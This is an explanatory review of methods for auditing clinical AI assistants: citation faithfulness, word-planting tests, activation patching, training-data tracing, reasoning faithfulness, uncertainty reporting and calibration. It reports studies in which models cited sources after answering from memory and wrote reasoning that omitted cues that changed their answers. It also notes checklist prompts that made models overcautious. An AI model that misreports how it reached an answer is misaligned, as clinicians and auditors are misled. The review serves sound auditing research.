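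When a passage conflicts with what a model learned in training, the model should mention the conflict. In about a quarter of all records, Qwen2.5-14B reported the value in the passage, gave the value from its training and added that the source appeared to be wrong. The other models did this in fewer than 1% of records. This kind of answer is the most useful to an auditor because it shows both values.

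These figures cannot be applied to the assistants that hospitals buy. The largest model tested had 14 billion parameters, the test covered only claims that contain a number, and Abbas and colleagues discarded around a fifth of the records because the answer gave neither the true nor the false value. The rate rose with model size within the Qwen family, but nobody knows whether it keeps rising in larger models.

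Their first attempt was flawed because they changed the text of the passages but not the titles, so a passage headed "2016 Summer Olympics" still displayed the true year. Correcting this roughly halved the rates. A hospital that runs the same test on its own guidelines would have to change the value in every heading, table and summary box, as well as in the text.

Abbas and colleagues also ran an automatic support checker on the answers, and it separated the two kinds of claim no better than chance. They attribute this to post-rationalization, in which a model answers from memory and picks a source that agrees with it. That explanation holds for everyday use, but in their experiment the checker failed because it was weak. They had removed the true value from every passage, so the passage cited for each from-memory claim contradicted it, and a careful reader would have noticed the wrong year.

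### Planting words in an irrelevant passage

A second test is whether the citation can be changed without changing the facts. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, asked Qwen2.5-7B who plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight*. It answered Heath Ledger and cited a passage from the article about him. They then copied four words of that answer, "Heath Ledger plays the", to the end of a passage about a Batman cartoon and asked again. The model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon passage, even though the Ledger passage was still available.

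After four words were planted in a passage that the model had not cited for a given claim, the model cited that passage for 14.0%, 9.1% and 14.8% of claims across three sets of questions based on Wikipedia. On a fourth set, based on other web pages, the figure was only 2.9%. The inputs were otherwise identical, so the planted words account for essentially the whole effect.

The meaning of this effect is less certain. Khan and Bhuyan point out that the altered passage does contain the claim's words, so a model told to answer only from the passages could be following its instructions when it cites that one. They didn't check by hand how often this explanation applies. The test does show that a model can favor a passage with matching words over one that answers the question.

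*The Knowledge Layer Model (KLM)* (2026) reports that Wallat and colleagues found a higher rate, with up to 57% of citations unfaithful in the settings they studied. Their planting test used a different and much larger model, counted only answers in which the planted words reappeared, and had no control condition. Khan and Bhuyan's results show that, without a control, a high citation rate can be mistaken for an effect of the planting. When they planted words in a passage that the answer already cited for another sentence, the answer still cited that passage in 79% to 90% of cases, compared with 100% when nothing was planted.

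Khan and Bhuyan also tested three search agents that other teams had trained from the same Qwen model, mainly by rewarding correct final answers. Two of them followed the planted words about as often as the original model. The third followed them somewhat more often, with a statistically significant increase of three percentage points on one of the four question sets. Rewarding correct answers did not improve the citations in the *MedAgent-R1* experiment either, but there it nearly doubled the share of fabricated claims. The two results are compatible because *MedAgent-R1* measured whether sources supported the claims and let the model do its own searching, while Khan and Bhuyan fixed the passages in advance.

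### What makes a model add a citation

Wallat's co-author Maria Heuss has since looked for the cause inside a model. In *How Do LLMs Cite?*, Van Dort and Heuss (2026) asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, short questions such as "What is the capital of Uganda?" They ran each question twice, once with a document that contained the answer ("Kampala is the capital of Uganda") and once with an irrelevant sentence of the same structure. They told the model to cite the document only if it was relevant.

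They then used activation patching. An activation is the set of numbers that one part of the network computes at a given word. The researcher copies an activation from one run into the other and observes whether the citation appears or disappears. Van Dort and Heuss measured D, the difference between the model's raw scores for an opening bracket, which starts a citation, and for a full stop, which ends the sentence without one:

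score = (D_patched − D_irrelevant) / (D_relevant − D_irrelevant)

Suppose D is 3 with the relevant document and −3 with the irrelevant one. If copying one activation into the irrelevant run raises D to 0, the score is (0 + 3) / (3 + 3) = 0.5, so that activation restores half of the tendency to cite.

Changing the activation at the word "Uganda" in the question was enough to restore or break the citation, even though the question is worded identically in both runs. Van Dort and Heuss infer that early layers mark a name in the question if it also occurs in the document, and that later layers use this mark to determine whether the model cites. They had expected the activation at the answer itself, "Kampala", to be central if citing depended on having taken the answer from the document, but it was not among the activations with the most effect on the citation.

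They could also adjust whether the model cited sources almost independently of how it answered. Amplifying the citation-promoting components by 20% restored more than 90% of missing citations and barely changed the accuracy of the answers. Weakening the components that citation depends on removed nine of 13 unwarranted citations and slightly reduced accuracy.

From this, van Dort and Heuss suggest that a citation can come from a separate process that runs alongside the one that produces the answer. The evidence for some separation is good, but they didn't map the components that generate the answer, so they can't say how much the two overlap. They also studied only one small model, mostly with a single document. If clinical assistants use the same shortcut, it would be a poor guide to relevance, because nearly every passage a drug search returns will contain the drug's name.

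### Removing a source

To measure how much a particular answer depended on a particular passage, a tester can delete the passage and see how much less likely the answer becomes. The model usually doesn't write a new answer for this. It recalculates the probability of the one it already gave. Liu, Kandpal and Raffel (2024), in *AttriBoT*, give the score for passage sᵢ as

τᵢ = log p(R | Q, C) − log p(R | Q, C without sᵢ)

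where R is the answer, Q the question and C the full set of passages. A high score means that the answer depended on the passage. Take an assistant that recommends a dose with a probability of 0.60 when it has passages A and B. The table gives invented probabilities for four situations, with natural logarithms.

| Situation | Probability without A | Probability without B | Probability without both | Score of A | Score of B |
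|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only A states the dose | 0.06 | 0.57 | 0.05 | 2.30 | 0.05 |
| A and B both state it | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| A gives the stage of kidney disease, B the dose for that stage | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.06 | 2.01 | 2.01 |
| Only A states the dose, but the model also learned it in training | 0.55 | 0.59 | 0.54 | 0.09 | 0.02 |

The test works well when only passage A states the dose. When two passages are redundant, both appear useless because either one is enough, although removing both causes a drop of 2.30. When the passages depend on each other, their scores add up to 4.02, far more than the 2.30 drop from removing both. Removing passages in groups can deal with either problem, but the number of combinations grows quickly, and even the basic test requires one calculation for each passage and one for the full set. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues,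 2024) introduces a method that needs less computation. It removes random combinations of passages and estimates each passage's score from the results.

More computation does not solve the last problem in the table. If the model learned the dose in training, removing A barely changes the answer, so A scores about as low as an irrelevant passage. Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026), in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, trained models on a set of cybersecurity documents, then gave them questions with three passages from that set and three they had not seen. They adapted four scoring methods to tell the two kinds of passage apart. The best method was right 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

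Trinh and colleagues suggest testing whether the model can answer correctly with a passage alone and whether it fails without it. In one of their tests, the highest-ranked passage alone produced 86% of the accuracy gain from using all the passages, but removing it reduced that gain by only 25% because the other passages contained much of the same information. An auditor who saw only the second figure would underestimate the passage's importance.

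Abbas and colleagues compared ten methods for distinguishing claims a model made from memory from claims it based on the passages it was given. They used claims from their test, where they knew which answers had followed the altered passages. They report the AUROC, the probability that a method ranks a random from-memory claim above a random passage-based one (0.5 is chance). Removing single passages gave an AUROC between 0.54 and 0.67. The best signal, with an average AUROC of about 0.79, was how much the passages changed the model's probabilities at the disputed word.

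That signal mainly shows whether the model *could* have answered without the passages. Qwen2.5-7B could produce 220 of the values unaided, yet in 191 of those cases it followed the altered passage. A warning based on the signal would often be wrong. If missing a from-memory claim costs c times as much as a false alarm, warnings pay off only when

share of correct warnings > 1 / (1 + c).

If a false alarm is as bad as a missed error, more than half of the warnings must be correct for them to do more good than harm, and the best detector reached only 45%. If a missed error is five times as bad, one correct warning in six is enough, and for one model warnings would then have reduced the total harm from missed errors and false alarms by up to 46%. But that meant flagging 35% of the model's claims, and few clinicians would keep reading warnings that frequent.

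Research agents add more steps between a source and the sentence that cites it. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) examines systems in which one component plans the work, others write short research notes, and a final component writes the report from the plan, the notes and a numbered list of web addresses. Each note has its own reference numbering. The annotators' instructions warn that a sentence in the report may be based only on the title of a listed source. The final component can also cite a paper it never processed, using another component's summary instead. A test that removes the summary from the last step would show only that the final component used it, so an auditor would need the notes as well as the papers.

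### Tracing an answer to the training data

If a model answers from its weights, the source is somewhere in its training data, but the weights don't record where. There are two main ways to work around this.

Text matching looks for the answer's wording in the training data. OLMoTrace, which the Allen Institute for AI released in 2025 for its own open models, searches trillions of words within seconds and highlights long stretches of an answer that occur verbatim in the training data. A match shows that the model had access to the wording, but not that a particular document caused the answer, because the same sentence may occur on thousands of pages. Text matching also misses facts that the answer paraphrases.

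Influence estimates address causation more directly. They ask how the model's error on an answer a would change if a training document z had counted slightly more:

influence(z, a) ≈ −∇L(a)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

Here L is the training error, ∇L describes how the error changes as each weight changes, and H describes how the error surface curves around the trained model. If learning from z and learning the answer a push the weights in the same direction, counting z more heavily in training lowers the error on a, and z is considered influential. For a model with billions of weights, H is far too large to compute exactly, so researchers approximate it. The result is a ranking of documents that probably contributed to the answer. An investigator can use it to find likely sources, but it is weak evidence about any one of them.

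Both methods require the training data, which developers of medical models rarely publish. *Fully Open Meditron* (Theimer-Lienhard, El-Amin and colleagues, 2026) compares what developers release. Google, for example, published MedGemma's weights but not its training data or the procedure for generating synthetic examples. The paper's own project, at the Swiss university EPFL, trains medical versions of five general models whose data, code and weights are already public. It publishes the medical training data, the prompts that produced the synthetic examples, the filtering steps, the code and the finished weights.

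With the training data and procedure published, an auditor who finds a wrong dose can search the data for it, see whether it came from a guideline or a synthetic example, and in principle remove it, retrain the model and test again. None of this is possible with the weights alone. Auditors can also see weaknesses in the procedure. GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, generated the synthetic examples, some of them based on 46,469 clinical guidelines. For examples with a known answer, the software accepted a response once its final answer matched. That doesn't guarantee the reasoning was sound, and the medical model learns from the reasoning too. Four physicians reviewed the prompts, but they looked at only three sampled question–answer pairs per prompt template.

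The sources also cannot be traced past GPT-OSS-120B, because OpenAI has not published that model's training data. *Tracing the Data Trail* (Hohensinner, Mutlu and colleagues, 2026) warns in general terms that a model trained on another model's output adds a second layer of unknown sources.

Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues' training raised the average score of the largest fully open model on medical tests from 47.2% to 53.8%. They conclude that full openness doesn't have to reduce performance, but their comparison with MedGemma doesn't show that a fully open model can match it. The version that a model judge preferred to MedGemma, in 58.6% of comparisons, was built on Google's Gemma, whose original training data is not public. Since MedGemma is also built on Gemma, the comparison is a fair test of their medical training data.

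### What remains possible with a closed model

Most commercial assistants run on closed models. The developer withholds the training data, so outsiders can't use text matching or influence estimates. They can't patch activations either, and Abbas and colleagues note that their detector requires probabilities that closed frontier models don't expose.

A hospital or laboratory that controls the document library can test whether a passage affects the answer, even without seeing the model's probabilities. On a test copy of the library, it can change a dose in the passage and count how often the answer changes to match, or run the same question 20 times with the passage and 20 times without it. If the recommendation appears in 18 answers with the passage and six without it, the passage clearly affects the recommendation. These tests require cooperation from whoever runs the search system, but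 not from the model's developer.

These tests describe how the assistant tends to behave, but they can't establish where a particular answer given last March came from, because the developer may have changed the model since then. According to *The Knowledge Layer Model (KLM)*, even an unchanged model can produce different outputs between runs at settings that should make them identical.

### Whether written reasoning can be taken at its word

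Many assistants now write out their reasoning before they answer, and some products display it. This reasoning reads like an account of how the model reached its answer, and researchers have tested whether that account is accurate. They ask a multiple-choice question twice, the second time with a cue added, such as a remark that a professor favours option C. If the answer switches to C, the cue very probably caused the switch, and the researchers check whether the reasoning mentions it.

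In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen, Joe Benton and colleagues at Anthropic used six kinds of cue to test whether models acknowledge what influenced their answers. When a cue had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it in about 25% of cases and DeepSeek R1 in about 39%. Otherwise, the reasoning gave other grounds for the answer. Both models date from early 2025, so the percentages are weak evidence about current ones, and the questions came from general knowledge and science tests.

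The design is easy to apply to medicine, where referral letters contain many cues. A tester could take a set of cases, add "the referring doctor suspects pulmonary embolism" to half of them, and count how often the assistant changes its diagnosis without mentioning the letter. A consultant would want to know this, because a second opinion that merely follows the first has little value.

Reasoning also may not accurately describe the research process. Khan and Bhuyan cite a 2025 study, *Beyond Correctness*, which found that the reasoning of two search agents did not always match the searches they had issued, the information they had retrieved or the answers they gave. These mismatches are easier to detect than the influence of a cue, because an auditor who has the search log can compare it with the reasoning line by line. Detecting a cue's influence requires running the case again without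 it.

So it makes sense to store the reasoning as part of the output, but not to treat it as a reliable account of how the answer was produced. It may contain a mistaken assumption that isn't visible in the final answer, or an objection to a source, like those Qwen2.5-14B wrote. If the reasoning doesn't mention the referral letter, that isn't evidence that the letter had no effect on the answer.

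### Evidence from inside the model

If the model's own account is unreliable, an auditor might prefer to examine the model's computation. In feature analysis, researchers look for patterns of activation that correspond to a recognisable concept, such as a disease. In circuit analysis, they trace how these features interact to produce an answer.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey et al., Anthropic, 2025) gives a medical example. The researchers described a pregnant patient with high blood pressure and other symptoms to Claude 3.5 Haiku and asked which other symptom to check for. The question did not name pre-eclampsia, but features associated with it became active inside the model, and the model suggested asking about visual disturbances, a warning sign of the condition. When the researchers suppressed those features, the model suggested a different symptom. This is stronger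 evidence of how the model produced its answer than a written explanation, because the researchers changed the supposed cause and observed the effect.

Tracing a model's internal computation is slow and works for only some prompts. Lindsey and colleagues report that their method gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even then, it captures only part of the computation, and an expert has to interpret the features. Van Dort and Heuss note a similar limit in activation patching, which identifies the components involved but not the paths between them.

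*FACTUM* (Dassen, Kotula and colleagues, 2026) calculates four scores from a model's internal signals to detect citations whose source doesn't support the claim. The scores draw on the attention layers, which move information between words, and the feed-forward layers, which many researchers associate with stored knowledge. They could help flag unsupported claims, but detecting a post-rationalized citation to a source that does support the claim is a different problem.

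Routine audits would require saving the activations for every answer, or at least the exact model and input needed to recompute them. With a closed model, only the developer could do that. There is also no accepted standard for how much of the computation an analysis must explain before it counts as a finding, so two experts could reach different conclusions about the same answer and have no agreed way to decide between them. For now, these methods are better suited to investigating serious failures or studying a model's general behavior than to documenting each consultation.

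### Must clinical AI be explainable?

Philosophers, lawyers and clinicians were debating AI explanations before hospitals began using language models. In *Explainability for artificial intelligence in healthcare*, Amann, Blasimme and colleagues (2020) argue for requiring them. They distinguish understanding how a system reaches conclusions in general from understanding which features mattered for one patient. Doctors understand how a blood test works, for instance, but the laboratory doesn't explain each patient's result. They think some uses of AI need only the general explanation, while riskier ones need both.

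If the software recommends one treatment and the doctor favours another, an explanation can help the doctor find out which of them is wrong. A model from Mount Sinai hospital in New York that seemed to recognise high-risk patients from X-rays had actually learned to recognise the X-ray machine used for patients in intensive care, and it performed much worse at other hospitals. An explanation that highlighted traces of the equipment in the images would have exposed the error before anyone used the model on patients.

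They also argue that unexplained recommendations undermine consent, because patients can't judge whether a recommendation fits their values if nobody can tell them what it is based on. A system built to maximise survival, for example, may be wrong for someone who cares more about avoiding suffering. Doctors who can't examine a recommendation may also follow it to avoid being blamed for ignoring it.

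*On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* (Blackman and Veerapen, 2025) rejects a general requirement that clinical AI be explainable. Blackman and Veerapen agree that opaque systems should not make decisions alone, but they object that many arguments for explainability treat any use of an opaque tool as automated decision-making. A doctor who consults the tool still examines the patient and weighs other evidence. They compare such tools with clinical guidelines, which doctors follow responsibly without reconstructing how each recommendation was reached. They also argue that consent can't depend on a complete explanation, because patients can consent to treatment for a condition whose cause is unknown.

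Amann and colleagues had already answered an earlier version of this objection, which holds that a well-tested system is acceptable even if nobody knows how it works, since the same is true of many treatments. They reply that medicine's tolerance for unexplained treatments is no excuse for leaving out an explanation when one is possible. The reply concedes something too. In their legal discussion, they accept performance alone as sufficient where no explanation is possible. The disagreement is therefore narrower than it first appears, and much of it turns on whether a usable explanation exists. (Whether patients have a legal right to one is a separate matter.)

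The comparison with guidelines works less well for language models. A guideline has named authors, a date, a published review of the evidence and the same text for every reader. A doctor can rely on it without retracing the reasoning because other people have checked it and are accountable for it. An assistant writes a new answer each time, and nobody reviews it before the doctor reads it.

Amann and colleagues' case for explanations has also become harder to apply, because it assumed that an explanation would reveal the system's inner workings. A language model can produce a fluent explanation for any recommendation, and the cue experiments show that the explanation may leave out what determined the answer. Such an explanation could persuade a doctor who rightly disagreed with the model to accept its recommendation. Van Dort and Heuss cite evidence that even misleading explanations increase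 people's trust in AI output.

A rule requiring clinical assistants to explain their answers would therefore have to specify what the explanation is for. A doctor deciding on a dose needs the guideline passage, the patient's kidney function and any assumption that links them, and can check all of these without knowing how the model reached its answer. A developer who suspects that the assistant treats some groups of patients differently needs to know what caused its output. A written explanation is not enough to show this, so the developer has to change the input and compare the results.

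## Stating assumptions, uncertainty and missing information

An assistant's answer may assume a fact that nobody supplied, be less certain than it sounds, or lack evidence that would settle the question. The reader needs to see these limits, and a citation doesn't show them.

### Naming an assumption

Suppose a doctor asks for the dose of saxagliptin, a diabetes drug, for a 74-year-old woman and doesn't mention her kidney function. *FDARxBench* (2026), a benchmark of questions about generic drugs, contains the relevant rule. Patients with an eGFR below 45 should take 2.5 mg once a day, and the benchmark counts "the standard 5 mg" regardless of kidney function as a wrong answer. Here are two possible replies:

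- Give 5 mg once a day.
- Give 5 mg once a day. This assumes an eGFR of at least 45, because the question gave no value. If it is below 45, the dose is 2.5 mg once a day.

A passage on the standard dose supports the 5 mg in both replies, so both could pass a claim-level check. If the woman's eGFR is 38, 5 mg is twice her recommended dose, and the short reply contains no warning. The longer reply gives the doctor a number to look up. It also lets an auditor compare the stated assumption with that day's laboratory result and see whether the prescriber acted on it. With the short reply, the auditor can't tell whether the assistant assumed normal kidneys or didn't consider kidney function.

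The longer reply names the missing value, states the default and explains how the advice would change. "Consider renal function" only names the missing value, so the doctor has to work out the rest.

Suppose an AI assistant analyses a trial with 200 participants, 30 of whom have no final blood pressure reading, and reports an average fall of 10 mmHg. If it dropped those 30 people, it assumed that they resembled the other 170. If the blood pressure of those 30 didn't change, the average fall across all 200 is (170 × 10) / 200 = 8.5 mmHg. By reporting the number excluded and this alternative result, the assistant would let a colleague judge whether the assumption matters.

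An assistant should name only the missing facts that could change its answer, because a list of every unknown would be unreadable. *A knowledge-guided agentic framework for mitigating patient-context ambiguity in health queries* (2026) describes a way to find these facts. The software maps the question to several hypotheses in a network of medical facts, works out which missing fact would distinguish between them, and tries to obtain it before the model writes anything. The evidence comes from controlled tests on two tasks, not from real users.

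### Whether models notice what is missing

Assistants often don't ask for missing information. *Automatic Replication of LLM Mistakes in Medical Conversations* (2025) lists errors that include discussing new anti-seizure drugs without asking about the patient's age, weight, kidney and liver function or other medicines. In the simulated consultations of *AIPatient Arena* (2026), the patient's past medical history was the most common omission for most models, and they often failed to follow up on vague replies.

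*Can I Take Another Dose?* (Kousar, Han and colleagues, 2026) measured this on 230 everyday questions about paracetamol and ibuprofen. The right response was yes, no or "ambiguous", which mostly meant that the question left out a decisive fact, such as the time of the last dose. The study tested eight models with four prompts: a plain one, one with a checklist of things to verify (including missing information), one with a sheet of drug facts, and one with both. The table gives the results for the two newest models.

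| Model | Prompt | Correct overall (%) | Prohibited doses approved (%) | Ambiguous questions recognised (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | Plain | 62.2 | 22.8 | 69.0 |
| | Checklist | 30.9 | 0.0 | 95.2 |
| | Drug facts | 65.7 | 28.9 | 33.3 |
| | Both | 60.4 | 14.9 | 71.4 |
| GPT-5.6-terra | Plain | 54.8 | 14.9 | 78.6 |
| | Checklist | 42.6 | 5.3 | 95.2 |
| | Drug facts | 67.0 | 14.9 | 66.7 |
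| | Both | 62.2 | 12.3 | 76.2 |

With the plain prompt, the other six models, which are older or smaller, recognised fewer of the ambiguous questions, from 7.1% for Mistral-7B to 57.1% for Qwen2.5-14B.

The checklist made all eight models more cautious, sometimes too cautious to be useful. GPT-5.4-mini approved no prohibited doses, but it was right less often than a program that always answers yes (32.2%). The drug facts had the opposite effect. Every model became more accurate, but six of the eight recognised fewer ambiguous questions. This suggests that better sources could make silent assumptions more common in retrieval-augmented generation. The evidence is limited, with only 42 ambiguous questions and one fixed sheet of facts.

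A test of longer conversations gives better results for current models, but the scores depend on which models grade the answers. *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (Afrasyab, 2026) took 50 conversations from HealthBench, OpenAI's collection of health dialogues, deleted the second half of the user's last message and checked whether the model still gave a confident, definitive answer. With GPT-5.5 as the judge, Claude Opus 4.8 gave such an answer in 6% of cases, GPT-5.5 in 14%, Grok 4.3 in 16% and Gemini 3.5 Flash in 28%. When only judges from other companies graded each model, the rate rose to 30% for GPT-5.5, 8% for Claude, 21% for Grok and 33% for Gemini.

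On a sample of 50 responses, the four model judges accepted between 66% and 84% as suitably cautious, while two independent clinicians accepted 52% and 70%. The true rate of overconfident answers may therefore be well above the first set of figures. However, the deletions were crude. Of the 33 distinct messages behind the sample, 14 could still be answered, and seven asked for rewriting or administrative help, where caution isn't the main concern. Most of the 33 broke off in the middle of a word, which made it obvious that something was missing.

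Multiple-choice tests produce more dramatic results, but these need careful reading. *When Confidence Fails* (Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues, 2026) removed the correct option from 500 medical exam questions and offered "Insufficient information to determine the correct answer" in its place. GPT-5 chose this replacement only 19% of the time. But the questions still contained all their clinical details, so "insufficient information" wasn't quite true. Afrasyab's version offered "None of the other answers is correct" instead. Four newer models picked a wrong option in 6% to 18% of questions from one exam collection, and in 25% to 41% from the collection that Tahermazandarani and colleagues used. The wording of the option probably accounts for part of the difference between the two tests.

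### Evidence that the assistant did not have

Sometimes the user has supplied every relevant fact but the literature is thin. *User Beware* (Hambrick, Dubinsky and colleagues, 2026) tested six assistants on one such subject, antibiotic doses for critically ill patients with kidney failure. Between July and September 2025, six investigators put three cases to each assistant, generally using the free version, and collected 18 responses from each. Claude acknowledged uncertainty about its ability to answer in all 18, OpenEvidence in nine, Gemini and Perplexity in six each, Copilot in one and ChatGPT in none. ChatGPT's doses matched the investigators' reading of the literature only half the time.

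An acknowledgement that appears in every response can't help a reader tell good responses from bad ones. Claude's constant caution was reasonable on these questions because they were all hard. If it were equally cautious about routine doses, doctors would soon stop reading its acknowledgements.

A general disclaimer such as "I am not a doctor" applies equally to a correct dose and a fatal one. Disclaimers have also become rare. *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models* (2025) found them in 26.3% of language models' answers to medical questions in 2022 and 0.97% in 2025. It recommends making disclaimers compulsory and adapting them to the severity of the case and the type of question. Adapting them matters more than making them compulsory, because a specific statement tells a doctor what to worry about and an auditor what to look up. An example is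 "The dose for this child is extrapolated from adult studies, because the search found no study of children on this type of dialysis." The words "the search found" are important too, because a search can miss studies, which is a central difficulty in literature reviews. The US Food and Drug Administration similarly asks that decision-support software show clinicians its knowns and unknowns.

*Towards Reliable Medical LLMs* (Ren, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) presents MedConf, a system that derives its confidence in a diagnosis from an explicit list of evidence. It retrieves the typical symptoms of the proposed disease and marks each one as supported by the patient's account, contradicted by it or missing from it. The confidence score is a weighted sum of these marks. In simulated consultations, it separated right from wrong diagnoses better than the average of 27 existing methods. Even when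 the score is off, a reviewer can read the list to see which symptoms the consultation didn't cover.

### What calibration measures

An assistant is calibrated if its stated confidence agrees with the share of answers that turn out correct. Of all the answers it gives with 80% confidence, 80% should be right. The usual measure of failure is the expected calibration error (ECE), which sorts answers into groups by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy:

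ECE = Σ (n_g / n) · |accuracy_g − confidence_g|

Here n_g is the number of answers in group g and n the total. Take an assistant that gives 200 answers:

| Stated confidence | Answers | Correct | Gap | Weighted gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 100 | 75 | 0.15 | 0.075 |
| 60% | 100 | 55 | 0.05 | 0.025 |

The ECE is 0.075 + 0.025 = 0.10, so the stated confidence is off by ten percentage points on average.

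Confidence figures can have a low ECE without being useful. The assistant in the table was right 130 times out of 200, or 65%. If it had attached "65% confident" to every answer, its ECE would be zero, but nobody could use the figure to decide which answers to check. Researchers therefore also report the AUROC, which here is the probability that a random correct answer has a higher confidence than a random wrong one. The assistant in the table has an AUROC of 0.61, compared with 0.5, the level of chance, if it had given 65% for every answer.

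Calibration on ordinary questions may not carry over to unusual ones. GPT-5's expected calibration error was 0.04 on Tahermazandarani and colleagues' unaltered questions and 0.60 after they removed the correct options.

### Three sources of a confidence figure

The simplest method is to ask the model how sure it is. *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions* (Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues, 2025) tested this with nine models on 2,522 US medical exam questions. Typical stated confidence ranged from 90 to 100 out of 100, whether or not the answers were right. The AUROC, which measures how well stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones, ranged from about 0.5 to 0.7, where 0.5 is no better than chance.

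They also recorded the token probability, the probability that the model assigned to the letter it chose. Its AUROC was higher for every model, between 0.71 and 0.87. When GPT-4o's token probability was above the best cut-off, 98% of its answers were correct, compared with 66% below it. However, none of these models is newer than 2024, and a single letter is the easiest case. A paragraph has hundreds of tokens, and many of their probabilities reflect the choice of words more than the facts. Some developers also withhold the probabilities, as OpenAI did for GPT-5 in Tahermazandarani and colleagues' experiment.

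The remaining option is to ask the same question several times and measure agreement, which works with any model but multiplies the cost. Testoni and Calixto (2026), in *Calibrated?*, drew ten answers to each four-option question and calculated

confidence = 1 − H(p) / log 4

where H(p) = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ is the entropy, a measure of how widely the answers are spread across the options. If all ten agree, the confidence is 1. If eight choose A and two choose B, H(p) is 0.50 and log 4 is 1.39 (in natural logarithms), so the confidence is 0.64.

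No single method of measuring confidence works best in every setting. *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA* (2026) found that agreement was better calibrated than stated confidence on questions about medical images, and that no prompt wording consistently helped. For long scientific answers, *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* (2026) also supports using agreement in meaning over token probabilities. But in Kousar and colleagues' dosing test, token probabilities had an ECE of 0.33 to 0.45 and stated confidence 0.23 to 0.41, so both were poor. Ren and colleagues found that some stated-confidence methods did better on two sets of consultations and markedly worse on exam cases. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) reports that which signal looks better can depend on how they are compared, even when the answers stay the same. A hospital or laboratory would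 therefore have to test a confidence score on its own questions before relying on it.

Agreement can also be high when the model is wrong. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) defines a self-consistent error as one where the model gives the same wrong answer in its original response and in all 15 repeated samples. Such an error would get a perfect agreement score. In the dosing test, GPT-5.6-terra's repeated answers matched its most common answer 93.6% of the time, but with the plain prompt it was right on only 54.8% of questions.

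Disagreement between repeated answers is more informative than agreement. When Hambrick and colleagues put the same case to the same assistant three times, ChatGPT's recommended daily doses varied by an average of 469% of the lowest dose, and OpenEvidence's by 50%. A doctor who saw all three of ChatGPT's doses would know not to rely on any of them.

### Declining to answer

An assistant can use a confidence score to abstain, or decline to answer, when the score is too low. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) describes the trade-off in terms of coverage, the share of questions answered, and risk, the error rate among those answers. The assistant with 200 answers has 100% coverage and a risk of 70/200 = 35%. If it gives only the answers at 90% confidence, coverage falls to 50% and risk to 25%.

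*Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) tested models on checking scientific claims and on questions about biomedical abstracts. Abstaining on low-confidence items often halved the error rate. An error rate is therefore hard to interpret without the coverage (the share of questions answered), since a vendor can lower the error rate by having the assistant answer fewer questions.

Where to set the threshold depends on how bad a mistake is. If a correct answer is worth 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −c, answering pays off only when the probability p of being correct satisfies

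p > c / (1 + c).

With c = 4, the threshold for answering is 0.8. The assistant answers 100 questions with a stated confidence of 90%, but only 75 of the answers are correct, so they score 75 − (4 × 25) = −25. It should have declined these questions, but its miscalibrated confidence put them above the threshold.

The prompt can also change how often a model abstains. In *Knowing When to Abstain* (2026), a benchmark of medical questions, the small open model Qwen3-14B abstained on 22% of questions when given only instructions and on 1% when the prompt included a few examples. An auditor investigating why an assistant answered a question it should have declined would need the prompt and the threshold in use at the time.

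### One figure for many claims and many patients

A clinical answer usually contains several claims, and a single confidence figure for the whole answer can hide the weakest claim. Suppose the saxagliptin reply makes three claims, with probabilities of 0.98, 0.95 and 0.40 of being correct. The average is 0.78, which looks acceptable, although the third claim is more likely wrong than right.

*Claim-Level Confidence Calibration for Reliable Decision Making with Large Language Models* (2026) proposes a system that splits and checks an answer much as atomic fact-checking does, but gives each claim its own score, adjusted with a correction fitted on questions with known answers. The system can then search for more evidence on the weak claim or send it to a person instead of rejecting the whole answer. If it needs one score for the whole answer, it can use the lowest, here 0.40, instead of the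 average. *Think Through Uncertainty* (2026) trains the model itself to attach a confidence to each claim.

Averages over patients can mislead in the same way. An assistant might report 80% confidence in each of 1,000 answers and be right for 747 of 900 younger patients (83%) but only 53 of 100 older ones (53%). Its overall accuracy would be 80% and its ECE zero, even though its confidence for older patients would be 27 points too high.

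A model's calibration can differ between patient groups. The prognosis model in *Retrieval-Augmented Multimodal Language Model with Heterogeneous Evidence Integration for Clinical Prognosis* (2026) had an expected calibration error of 0.096 in the youngest age group and 0.173 in the oldest. The outcomes it predicted were also more than twice as common in the oldest group, so age itself may not be the cause.

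Testoni and Calixto added a single sentence about the patient's sexual orientation to otherwise identical exam cases and measured how the models' Brier scores changed. The Brier score is the average squared difference between confidence and outcome (1 if correct, 0 if not), so lower is better. When the sentence said that the patient identified as homosexual, the score worsened by 29% for Llama-3.1-70B and 6% for GPT-5.1. When it said "heterosexual" instead, the score worsened by 14% for Llama-3.1-70B and improved by 2% for GPT-5.1. Some of the worsening reflects lost accuracy, which also affects the Brier score, and the absolute changes were small because both models started with scores below 0.1.

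In one of their cases, Testoni and Calixto asked GPT-5.1 why a patient's kidneys were failing, without giving it answer options. It correctly answered cirrhosis of the liver. With the added sentence, its answer was HIV, which nothing in the case supported, and its confidence stayed high. A rule that sends only low-confidence answers to a doctor would not have sent this one. They advise against simply deleting such details from the record, because the details can be clinically relevant. They recommend testing models on paired cases like these before deployment and checking that the confidence score remains reliable for each group.

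## Keeping a record from which a past answer can be reconstructed

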